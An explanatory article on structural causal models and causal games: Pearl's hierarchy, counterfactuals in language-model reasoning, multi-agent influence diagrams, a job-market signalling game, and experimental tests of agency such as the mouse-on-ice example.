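# Structural causal models and causal games as tools for studying cognition in AI systems

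## What does a structural causal model say that a correlation does not?

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system mathematically, with an equation for how each part responds to whatever directly affects it. These equations let one work out what would happen if somebody changed one part from outside. A correlation, the tendency of two things to occur together, is not enough to work this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces this kind of modelling to the statistics of the 1920s and the American biologist Sewall Wright. Econometricians, epidemiologists and philosophers have since added to it, and most AI researchers use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version.

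AI researchers use SCMs to define terms such as agency, belief and deception exactly, and to test claims about how neural networks work internally. Some of this work requires causal games, which extend SCMs by adding agents with choices and utilities. All of this work depends on distinguishing correlation from causation.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. A language model (a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time) answers questions, half of them hard and half easy. Before each answer it writes out some reasoning, which may be long or short. It reasons at length on 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones. Its accuracy is as follows:

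| | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 95% | 90% |
| Hard question | 50% | 40% |

In both rows of the table, answers after long reasoning are right more often than answers after short reasoning, and forbidding long reasoning would lower overall accuracy from 69.5% to 65%. But an engineer whose logs don't record difficulty would see only that answers are right 59% of the time after long reasoning and 80% of the time after short reasoning. The engineer might then conclude that long reasoning does harm, and forbid it.

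### Variables, equations and arrows

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define an SCM as a set of variables that the model is meant to explain, a set of background variables whose causes lie outside the model, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables, or noise terms, stand for everything else that affects the explained variables.

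The example needs three variables. H is 1 for a hard question, L is 1 for long reasoning and C is 1 for a correct answer. Their equations are:

- H = U_H, where U_H is a fair coin toss
- L = 1 if U_L is below 0.2 + 0.6H, otherwise 0
- C = 1 if U_C is below the accuracy in the table for that H and L, otherwise 0

U_L and U_C are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so U_C falls below 0.4 in 40% of cases, which is the accuracy on hard questions after short reasoning. The values of the three noise terms determine every other variable.

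The equations in a structural causal model run in one direction, from causes to effects, unlike those of algebra. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a gas grill on which the flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not). Lighting the grill with kerosene changes the flame and cooks the meat, but does not turn on the gas.

A causal graph shows which variables appear in which equations. Here it has arrows from H to L, from H to C and from L to C. The graph leaves out the numbers in the equations, and most of its content is in the missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from C to L, for instance, is a claim that whether the answer is right has no influence on how long the reasoning was.

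### Seeing and doing

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association concerns what one should expect on observing something. Of the answers that follow long reasoning, 80% are to hard questions, and so

P(C = 1 | L = 1) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.59.

The same sum for short reasoning, where 80% of the questions are easy, gives 0.80.

An intervention, written do(L = 1), sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the equations this means striking out the line for L and writing L = 1 in its place, with every other line left as it was. The person or process that does the setting need not be human: according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is any suitably independent causal process. Difficulty now has no say in the length of the reasoning.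 Half of the questions are hard, as before, and

P(C = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.725.

Forcing short reasoning gives 0.65. Only the weights differ between the two calculations. Long reasoning is evidence that the question was hard, unless someone imposed it. Difficulty is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and its supposed effect. If the logs recorded difficulty and the graph is right, the engineer could have calculated the 72.5% without an experiment, by averaging the table's left column over all questions.

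Confounding can also make something harmful look good. In another invented example, from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if everyone were given the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody were, 40% would. The drug looks good because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a certain symptom, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have that symptom.

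Real reasoning logs often resemble the invented ones. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was 93.3% accurate in the third and fourth groups and 44.4% accurate in the longest, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model was struggling. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy in the longest group was only a few points below its best. In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025), a predictor of how much reasoning a model would need gave higher estimates for harder problems, which is independent evidence for the arrow from difficulty to length.

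Comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for difficulty and any other property of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) did this and found that length mattered mainly on questions the model could solve some of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the usual length of a correct attempt, and lower for shorter or longer attempts. However, an early wrong turn may still be what makes an attempt long.

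Intervening is more direct. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) forced a model to keep reasoning and compared the results with 312 answers on which the model had reasoned for more than 8,000 tokens without being forced. Between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, accuracy was 52.4% with forcing and 52.1% without, and between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens it was 48.2% and 47.3%. Very long reasoning therefore seems to lower this model's accuracy, and the reversal in the invented example does not occur in this model at those lengths. The close match would be expected if there were little confounding at those lengths, but it could also be a coincidence produced by different mixes of questions. Extra reasoning helped up to about 7,500 tokens on the hardest problems, while the best budget for the easiest was about 1,000.

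### One wrong answer

Suppose that in one case from the invented example, the question was hard, the model reasoned briefly, and the answer was wrong. Would the answer have been right if the model had reasoned at length? This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in a case whose actual outcome is already known. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) contrasts such questions, which typically concern the past, with questions about interventions, which typically concern the future.

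Long reasoning is 50% accurate across all hard questions, but that may not be the right estimate for this question, which has already been answered incorrectly once. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard procedure in three steps.

1. *Abduction.* Use what happened to revise the probabilities of the noise terms. The answer was wrong at a threshold of 0.4, so U_C must lie between 0.4 and 1, and every value in that range is equally likely.
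2. *Action.* Replace the equation for L by L = 1. The question stays hard.
3. *Prediction.* Solve the equations again with the revised noise. The threshold is now 0.5, so the answer comes out right only if U_C lies between 0.4 and 0.5. That is 0.1 out of a range of 0.6, or 1/6.

The result depends on the assumption that short and long reasoning share one noise term. If each length instead had its own independent noise term, failure after short reasoning would give no information about the term for long reasoning, and the chance that long reasoning would have succeeded would be 1/2.

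No experiment on separate attempts can decide between these two models. Each attempt is either long or short, and on hard questions both models give 50% for the one and 40% for the other. To see what the data leave open, it helps to sort attempts by how they would turn out under each length, a device that *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) uses for patients and treatments. On hard questions there are four kinds of attempt:

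| Kind of attempt | One shared noise term | Independent noise terms | Opposed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at either length | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Right only if long | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Right only if short | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Wrong at either length | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that long would have rescued a short failure | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

In the last column, long reasoning fails for the random numbers with which short reasoning succeeds. Experiments fix the sum of the first two rows at 50% and the sum of the first and third at 40%. Any split with those sums fits equally well, so the answer can lie anywhere from 1/6 to 5/6. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) derives such a family of models for any cause and effect with two values each.

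Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models of a treatment that agree on every observation and every trial but give opposite answers about a patient who took the treatment and died. One model implies that the patient would certainly have died without it, and the other that the patient would certainly have lived. Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that, for almost all SCMs, complete knowledge at one level of the hierarchy leaves some questions at the next level open. Exceptions include models in which one variable merely copies another.

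Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but it requires something besides the data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, accordingly describe their field as one that needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) works out which counterfactual quantities follow from the full set of experimental results. In the example, it would be enough to assume that longer reasoning never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The third row of the table would then be zero and the answer would be 1/6. Experiments can refute this assumption but cannot confirm it. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, accuracy fell under forced reasoning, which counts against the assumption for very long reasoning in that model.

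Trying the failed question again with more reasoning comes close to the counterfactual without reaching it. The researchers behind *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) did this with programming tasks: they raised the permitted number of reasoning steps on failed attempts and ran the tasks again. That is a useful experiment, but a second run draws new noise. In the invented example it would succeed half of the time whichever column of the table is true. (If part of the noise stayed with the question from run to run, running the same question at both lengths would reveal it, and the sensible course would be to make that lasting feature a variable.)

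Language models have an advantage over patients here, because their noise comes from software and a researcher can keep it. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler picks one at random. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) writes the sampler as an SCM. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If researchers store the state of the random number generator, they can change one word of an earlier output and regenerate the rest with the same noise. In the paper's illustration, a model has said that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. Changing "blue" to "purple" with fresh noise leads to a different kind of sentence, while with the old noise the text continues that purple is the colour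 of lavender.

Chatzi and colleagues point out that different samplers can produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals. They chose theirs because it tends to keep the original token unless a change makes that token relatively less likely. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same type of sampler but infers the noise from the finished text, which is abduction in the literal sense.

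### Assumptions behind the numbers

Everything so far depends on the choice of variables. "Length" lumps together reasoning that checks each step and reasoning that repeats itself. If the two affect accuracy differently, do(L = 1) has no definite result until we specify which kind of long reasoning to impose. Whether one variable is a direct cause of another also depends on which other variables the model includes. Philosophers have no agreed test for a good choice of variables. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald examines what makes a causal model apt.

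The calculations also assumed that no common cause of L and C is missing from the model. Suppose that some of the hard questions are badly worded, and that bad wording makes the reasoning longer and a correct answer less likely. The long attempts at hard questions would then include disproportionately many badly worded ones, and the true benefit of long reasoning would be larger than the ten points in the table. With wording left out of the model, the noise terms of L and C would no longer be independent. Hammond and colleagues assume independence for simplicity, whereas Bareinboim and colleagues allow for dependence. Assigning the length at random removes this bias from the estimate of the average effect, which is the main reason to run experiments.

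Experiments also need an assumption, which is that the intervention changes only its target. This is hard to arrange in a language model. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) studied how reasoning affects a model's reading of words such as "some" and "or". Switching reasoning off altogether also altered the template around the prompt, so the paper based its conclusions about the amount of reasoning on token budgets, which left the template and the network's weights unchanged. Because budgets cut thoughts off in the middle, it also compared uncapped attempts of different lengths. Interventions inside the network can also change more than their target. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* reports that commonly used techniques have considerable undesired side effects.

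### Cognition as a set of causal roles

Reasoning length is easy to count, so it is an obvious candidate for a variable in an SCM. A memory or a belief can also be a variable, because many ordinary words for mental states identify them largely by their causes and effects. For example, remembering a telephone number is roughly being in a state that was caused by hearing the number and that later guides one's dialling. Functionalism is the philosophical view that a mental state is nothing more than such a role, but one can study the role without accepting functionalism.

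In an SCM, the memory would be a variable with an arrow from what the system heard and an arrow to what it dials. These arrows can be tested. If a researcher changes the state and leaves everything else alone, the dialling should change to match. If it does not, the state was not functioning as a memory, however well it correlated with the number. The test is the same whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that causal models presuppose that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and do not require a particular physical process to connect the two.

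Structural causal models leave open whether a system has experiences, because two systems that satisfy the same equations, with the same noise, get the same answers to questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. If one system felt something and the other did not, no variable in the model would represent the difference. A functionalist about experience would say that there could be no such difference, provided that the model includes the right roles. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living tissue would say that the model leaves out what matters for experience. An experiment can establish whether a system has a state with a given role, but the dispute is over whether any such role is enough for experience.

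## How is an agent represented in a causal model?

A memory can be a single variable in a structural causal model (SCM), with an arrow from whatever caused it and an arrow to whatever it guides. An agent is harder to represent because its choices depend on what it can observe and which outcomes it prefers, and it may change its whole way of choosing when circumstances change. In an ordinary SCM, every variable has an equation that stays the same until someone replaces it. A causal game leaves out the equations for the agents' choices and adds a description of how the agents make those choices.

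### From influence diagrams to causal games

Causal games developed from influence diagrams, which Howard and Matheson described in 1984. An influence diagram is a graph of one agent's decision problem, with three kinds of variables. Nature sets the chance variables, according to fixed probabilities. The agent sets the decision variables. Utility variables are numbers that measure how good the outcome is for the agent, and they have no outgoing arrows. The agent's payoff is their sum. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) explains that this splits the payoff into parts that each depend on only a few other variables.

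An arrow into a decision variable is an information link, meaning the agent knows the value at the arrow's tail when it decides. The other arrows show probabilistic dependence between variables, as in a Bayesian network. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes a progression from Bayesian networks, which contain only moves by nature, to influence diagrams, which add one player, and then to multi-agent influence diagrams, which allow any number of players.

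Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to several agents. In their example, Alice may build a patio, but a tree in Bob's yard would block her view of the ocean. She can poison the tree. Bob can't tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. His decision therefore has an information link from the tree's sickness but none from the poisoning. When Alice decides about the patio, she knows whether a doctor came but not how healthy the tree is.

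A decision rule gives the probability of each action for everything the agent might observe. Bob's might be to call the doctor 90% of the time if the tree looks sick and never otherwise. An agent's policy is all of its decision rules together. Once every agent has a policy, every variable has a defined probability distribution, so one can calculate each agent's expected utility. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent could raise its expected utility by changing its policy while the others kept theirs.

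To choose well, Alice has to know how Bob responds to a sick tree, because a doctor might undo the effect of the poison. Bob doesn't need to know how likely Alice was to use poison, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and its chance of dying depends on that and on the doctor, whatever made it sick. Koller and Milch say that one decision is strategically relevant to another if the agent making the second needs to know the rule for the first to choose well. They also show how to find these dependencies from the graph alone. To test whether Bob's decision is relevant to Alice's, their method gives his decision an extra parent that stands for his rule, and checks whether that parent could still carry information about Alice's utility once her choice and observations are known.

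The rule behind an action can still matter after the action has been seen. Suppose one player in a card game looks at a card and bets, and the other player sees only the bet. The second player has to know the first player's rule to work out what the bet reveals about the card.

The graphs can also be much smaller than the alternatives. Koller and Milch describe landowners along a new road deciding in turn what to build. Each owner knows something private about their own land and sees only the two plots just to the north. With 20 owners and two values for each variable, a tree of all possible histories would have 2^40 endpoints, about a trillion. The diagram has 60 variables, and none of its tables has more than 32 rows.

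The arrows between chance variables in an influence diagram need not be causal, so the diagram cannot in general predict the effects of interventions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, by Hammond and colleagues, defines a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram that correctly predicts these effects whatever policies the agents adopt. A structural causal game also has noise terms, and becomes an SCM once each agent has a deterministic policy. It can therefore be used to answer counterfactual questions as well.

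### The job-market game

Hammond and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a worker who hopes a firm will hire them. The worker is either hard-working or lazy, each with a probability of 50%. The worker knows their own temperament and decides whether to go to university. The firm's automated hiring system observes only the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job.

A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 for a hard worker and by 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. In the table below, the worker's payoff comes first in each pair.

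| | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, university | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no university | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, university | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no university | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

In this game, university matters to the firm only for what it may reveal about an applicant's temperament. If the firm thinks that an applicant is hard-working with probability b, an offer is worth 3b − 2(1 − b) = 5b − 2 to it, and a rejection is worth −b. The firm does best to make an offer if b > 1/3 and to reject if b < 1/3, and it is indifferent if b = 1/3.

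There are three kinds of Nash equilibrium:

| | Firm's response to university | Firm's response to no university | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | Hires with any probability q | Hires | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers go | Hires | Hires with probability 80% | 4 |
| Everybody goes | Hires | Hires with probability 60% or less | 3.5 |

If nobody goes to university, an applicant without a degree is hard-working with probability 1/2, so the firm hires. The worker gets 5 and could only lose by paying for university. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates can be anything.

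If half of the hard workers go and no lazy ones do, every graduate is hard-working and the firm hires them all. The people without a degree are the other hard workers, who make up a quarter of the population, and the lazy workers, who make up half. So b is exactly 1/3 and the firm is willing to randomise. A hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by staying away, so they are also willing to randomise. A lazy worker gets 3 by going and 4 by staying away.

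If every worker gets a degree, the firm learns nothing from it and hires all graduates. Hard workers get 4 and lazy workers get 3, an average of 3.5. A lazy worker would do better without a degree if the firm hired people without one more than 60% of the time, because being hired without a degree is worth 5 and 0.6 × 5 = 3.

### Why agents break an assumption of causal modelling

Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that one equation can change without affecting the others. The calculations with do(L = 1) in the previous section relied on this assumption, but it fails in the job market. Suppose that nobody goes to university, and that the share of hard workers falls from 50% to 20%. An offer is now worth 5 × 0.2 − 2 = −1 to the firm and a rejection is worth −0.2, so a firm that used to hire everybody hires nobody. Changing the equation for temperament has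 also changed the equation for hiring.

Hammond and colleagues represent this with a second layer of variables. Every variable in the game gets an extra parent, its mechanism variable, whose value is the rule or parameter that determines it. This value is the 50% probability for temperament, the payoff function for a utility variable, and the decision rule for a decision. A graph with these additions is called mechanised. Arrows between mechanism variables run only into decision rules and show what each agent's rule responds to.

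In the job market example, the firm's rule depends on the share of hard workers, the firm's own payoffs and the worker's rule. No arrow runs from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule, because those payoffs don't affect the firm's choice of rule once the worker's rule is given. The worker's rule also depends on the firm's rule, so the mechanised graph contains a loop even though the original graph has none.

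Each decision also needs a rationality relation, which lists the rules that the agent might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. The relation is usually best response, which allows any rule that maximises the agent's expected utility. Hammond and colleagues use a relation instead of a function because several rules can be equally good. For example, rules for the firm that differ only in how they treat graduates who never appear are equally good. A set of policies that satisfies all the relations is a rational outcome of the game. When every agent has one decision and plays a best response, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. There may be several rational outcomes because of the loop, and some choices of relations leave none.

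This kind of dependence is also useful in the other direction, as evidence that a system is an agent in the first place.

### Observing, forcing and announcing

Suppose somebody observes that the worker went to university. This rules out the equilibrium in which nobody goes, but the worker's expected utility still depends on the equilibrium. If half of the hard workers go, this worker must be hard-working and gets 4. If everybody goes, the observer learns nothing from this, and the expected utility is 3.5.

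Now suppose that somebody forces the worker to go to university, and the firm doesn't know. This is a post-policy intervention, which means that it happens after the agents have settled on their policies, so they can't adapt. It removes the arrow from temperament to university. Half of the workers who go are now lazy, and the average cost of university is 1.5. In the two equilibria where the firm hires all graduates, the worker's expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go, this is less than the expected payoff of 4 for a worker who is observed at university without the intervention. The payoffs differ because temperament is a confounder.

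In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the result depends on the firm's unused rule for hiring graduates. If the firm would hire them with probability q, the worker expects 5q − 1.5. The paper gives two values as the answer, −1.5 and 3.5, which correspond to q = 0 and q = 1. But every q in between is also part of an equilibrium. Since the paper defines the answer as the set of results from all rational outcomes, the answer is the whole interval from −1.5 to 3.5.

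A pre-policy intervention comes before the agents choose their policies, so they can take it into account. Suppose everyone knows that a lottery will send half of the workers to university, regardless of temperament. The firm then learns nothing about temperament from a degree, so b is 1/2 for every applicant and the firm hires everybody. The worker gets 5 and has a 50% chance of losing an average of 1.5 by going to university, for an expected utility of 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. The answer is unique this time because the firm has only one best response. In the mechanised graph, the lottery replaces the worker's decision rule, which affects the firm's rule through the arrow between them.

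The same change can have different effects depending on whether the agents know about it. If the lottery had been secret, the worker's expected utility could have been anywhere from 1.75 to 4.25. If university became compulsory for everyone and the firm knew, the firm would hire all graduates and the worker would get 3.5 for certain. If the compulsion were secret, 3.5 would be the upper limit of the worker's expected utility.

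Hammond and colleagues point out that the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions concerns what agents know when they choose their policies, not the order of moves in the game. In machine learning, if training gives a system its decision rule, a change to the environment before training is a pre-policy intervention, and the same change after training, with the system's parameters frozen, is a post-policy one.

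### Counterfactuals about agents that randomise

In the earlier example of the wrong answer, the chance that long reasoning would have succeeded was 1/6 or 1/2, depending on whether short and long reasoning shared a noise term. Agents that randomise raise the same problem, because their policies contain only probabilities. Assuming the agents are rational does not resolve this problem, because their expected utilities are the same either way.

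Suppose a firm hires 90% of graduates and 60% of other applicants, and has rejected someone without a degree. (These numbers are illustrative and are not an equilibrium.) If the firm uses one random number for both kinds of applicant, the chance that it would have hired this person if they had had a degree is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If it makes a separate draw for each kind, the chance is 90%.

Hammond and colleagues model an agent's randomness as separate draws, independent across the situations it might observe and across the decision rules it might use. When nothing more is known about how the agent randomises, they regard this as the natural reading of a policy that randomises afresh at each decision.

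If the random draws are independent across decision rules, even a slight change of rule can, oddly, reverse many individual decisions. Suppose the firm had hired 61% of people without degrees instead of 60%. With one shared random number, the rejected applicant would have had a 2.5% chance of a job under the new rule. With independent draws, the chance would have been 61%, and an applicant the firm did hire would have had a 39% chance of rejection. The sampler that Chatzi and colleagues chose for language models does nearly the opposite, because it favours the original token. For software, one can look up how the random numbers are used, so neither assumption is necessary.

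When a game has several equilibria and an intervention leads agents to choose new policies, it is also unclear how much we should infer from the equilibrium in the actual world about the one in the counterfactual world. One option is to keep every decision rule that the intervention could not have affected. Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm for this, but for most of the paper they follow the simpler principle of solving the whole game again. Doing so can discard relevant evidence. If we know which rule an agent was using, and the intervention could not have influenced it, the agent would presumably have used the same rule.

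The difficulty doesn't arise for post-policy counterfactuals, where all policies stay the same. Consider the expected utility that a worker who did not go to university would have had if they had gone. In the equilibrium where half of the hard workers go, a worker who didn't go is hard-working with probability 1/3. Their expected cost of university would have been 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, and the firm would have hired them, so their expected utility would have been 10/3, or about 3.33. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, it is 5q − 1.5, as before. The paper gives 3.5 as the only answer, which is correct only if nobody goes and the firm would have hired every graduate.

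### Trees and settable systems

Game theorists more often represent a game that unfolds over time as a tree, called an extensive-form game. Each branching point is a move by nature or a player, and each endpoint lists the payoffs. The job market example has five variables when drawn as a causal game. Drawn as a tree, it has seven branching points and eight endpoints, and dotted lines join the points that the firm cannot tell apart.

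*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) lists three advantages of these diagrams over game trees. They are often more compact, they show which variables are independent of each other, and they make explicit some structure that a tree obscures. Trees can be better for lopsided games, where one move ends the game and another leads to many more. The 2023 paper shows how to convert each form into the other without changing the Nash equilibria.

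The differences are larger for causal questions. The worker's choice appears at two points in the tree, once for each temperament, and nothing in the tree marks them as the same decision. The modeller has to add this before "the worker goes to university" can refer to a single intervention. A tree also puts all events in one order, and an intervention can only make a variable depend on earlier events in that order. Answers to counterfactual questions can depend on which tree the modeller chooses, unless all the randomness comes at the start.

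Causal structure can also help to solve a game. Suppose the firm cares only about whether the worker has a degree, not about temperament. The firm's decision is then easy to analyse separately, and the diagram contains three smaller parts that can be solved in isolation. The game tree has no such parts, because the firm still can't see the worker's temperament and its decision points remain grouped together.

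Settable systems, an earlier causal framework, can also represent optimisation and equilibrium. They split each variable into a response, which the rest of the system determines, and a setting, which the rest of the system receives. They also specify the algorithm by which agents choose actions and the procedure for selecting one equilibrium when there are several. A question therefore has one answer, whereas a causal game may give a range. This is an advantage if the modeller knows the algorithm, and Hammond and colleagues accept that settable systems may be more suitable for studying the details of a machine-learning process. If the modeller knows only that the agents respond sensibly to each other, specifying an algorithm means assuming more than they know.

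### The price of the assumptions

Hammond and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that all agents in a mechanised game know the true probabilities and everyone's payoffs. This common prior assumption is a strong one for AI systems, which may be wrong about their circumstances or about one another. Models in which agents hold different beliefs need additional formal structure.

The framework doesn't require perfect rationality. A rationality relation can describe an agent that acts at random or one that accepts any policy close enough to the best. But weaker assumptions rule out fewer outcomes. Suppose the worker won't change policy for a gain of 0.25 or less. Then the outcome in which everybody goes to university remains possible even if the firm hires 70% of people without degrees, whereas under perfect rationality the limit was 60%. Defining a rationality relation is also not evidence that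 a real system satisfies it.

Even when agents are perfectly rational, several equilibria can remain, so game theorists have devised stricter standards to remove implausible ones. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that rely on threats an agent would not carry out. Suppose that the firm could observe temperament. In one Nash equilibrium, it would hire hard workers only if they had degrees, and hard workers would go to university to avoid rejection. But the firm would not carry out this threat, because it would gain 3 by hiring a hard worker without a degree and lose 1 by refusing. Under subgame perfection, the firm hires all hard workers, and nobody goes to university.

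In the original game, the firm can't observe temperament, so no part of the game can be analysed on its own and subgame perfection rules out no equilibria. Trembling-hand perfection, which allows for a small chance of mistakes, doesn't help either. If lazy workers go to university by mistake twice as often as hard workers do, a third of the few graduates are hard-working, and the firm is again indifferent about hiring them. Neither standard, then, narrows the interval from −1.5 to 3.5. Narrowing it would require evidence about which equilibrium the agents are in, or a probability for each equilibrium.

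Another problem arises when an agent forgets its earlier choices. A decision rule randomises separately at each decision, so the agent can't coordinate them. In an invented game, a player writes "left" or "right" on each of two slips of paper, having forgotten the first slip when writing the second. The player wins a point from an opponent if the slips match and the opponent has guessed the other word. If the player always writes the same word, the opponent will guess it. If the player randomises so that neither guess is better for the opponent, the player wins at most a quarter of the time, because the slips often don't match. But if the opponent then guesses at random, the player could win half the time by writing "left" twice. One side can always do better by changing its strategy, so the game has no equilibrium.

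Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, restore equilibria by letting agents use mixed policies, in which an agent makes one random choice at the start and follows it throughout. In the example, the player would toss a coin before the game and write the same word on both slips. The opponent would also guess at random, and neither could do better. They also use correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the agents' choices. They note that imperfect recall is often unavoidable in teams, where several members with different information share one goal.

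Forgetting is part of the rules in the game of the slips, but in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) let an agent choose to have memory by giving up something else. They begin with a single-agent causal model in which the available actions can depend on earlier events. For example, an agent may be unable to spend more than it has. The model can also have open inputs, which are variables with neither an equation nor a probability distribution, and these allow one model to be connected to another. The model becomes a structural causal decision process, which repeats over time, once one specifies which variables at the end of a period become the inputs of the next and how much the agent discounts the future.

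In one example, a consumer sees how much money is available but not whether a rise in income is temporary or permanent. Past observations would help, but the consumer has no memory unless the modeller adds one. In the fullest version, the consumer makes three choices: how much to spend, how to update a stored estimate, and how accurately to retain that estimate until the next period. If the random error in memory has size r, remembering carries a penalty of 1/r, so halving the error doubles the penalty. The modeller can then treat how much to remember as a decision like any other and trace its effects on later choices through the graph.

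Benthall and Lujan argue that this goes beyond the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard AI model of an agent that acts over time without seeing the full state of its environment. Their argument depends on how researchers normally use POMDPs. They let the agent summarise everything it has observed in a belief, and update that belief correctly and without penalty. One could add a notebook to the environment and penalise the agent for writing in it, but the agent would still remember everything without the notebook. In a structural causal decision process, an agent knows only what its information links supply.

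Building a model from parts can also make it easier to solve. Suppose that a problem has two stages with 1,000 possible policies each, and that the second stage depends on the first only through one variable, such as savings, which has ten possible values. Searching through all combinations would mean checking a million policies. Solving the second stage once for each value and then solving the first stage takes about 11,000 checks. If the consumer also gets used to a high standard of living, the second stage depends on past spending too, so the solution has to track both variables. Benthall and Lujan have so far defined their processes for only one agent, and leave games between several such agents to future work.

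## Which experiments show that a system is an agent?

A causal game starts from a list of agents. In the job market example, it is obvious who the agents are, but it is less clear whether a thermostat or a trained neural network is an agent. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test in *Discovering Agents*. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

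The definition builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because of the profit it expects, so it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more careful with money. A rock may happen to fit a pipe and block the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Success alone therefore doesn't distinguish an agent from an object that happens to work. The experimenter has to change the consequences of the behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too.

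### A mouse on ice

In the main example from *Discovering Agents*, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves as intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A mouse that goes right succeeds if it moves as intended and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

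0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Going left succeeds in the other 30% of cases. Changing p and q has the following effects:

| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

The advantage of going right is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so the best choice reverses when only one of p and q crosses 0.5 and stays the same when both do. If q changes from 0.9 to 0.6 and the mouse doesn't change its behavior, that isn't evidence against its being an agent, because the best choice is still the same.

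The mouse must also be able to find out about the change. The experimenter can keep the new setting for many trials, until the mouse's behaviour settles. The change is then a pre-policy intervention, whereas a change confined to one later trial would be post-policy.

Suppose the mouse switches to going left when the cheese is mostly on the left, and also when the ice makes it slip 75% of the time. Its decision rule depends on both the cheese and the ice. Two further experiments show which of them is the goal.

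In one experiment, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the other experiment, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position by carrying it to a random square whatever it chose. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it was responding earlier because of what its choice could achieve. This second experiment rules out side effects, such as extra ice numbing the mouse's right paws and making it veer left. A mouse with numb paws would keep veering left even when its choice had no consequences.

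### From experiments to a game

Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into three algorithms. They use mechanism variables, which hold the rule or parameter behind each ordinary variable.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | Results of interventions on all ordinary and mechanism variables | A mechanised graph with some arrows marked as terminal |
| Algorithm 2 | The marked mechanised graph | A game graph showing decisions, utilities and agents |
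| Algorithm 3 | A game graph | The marked mechanised graph |

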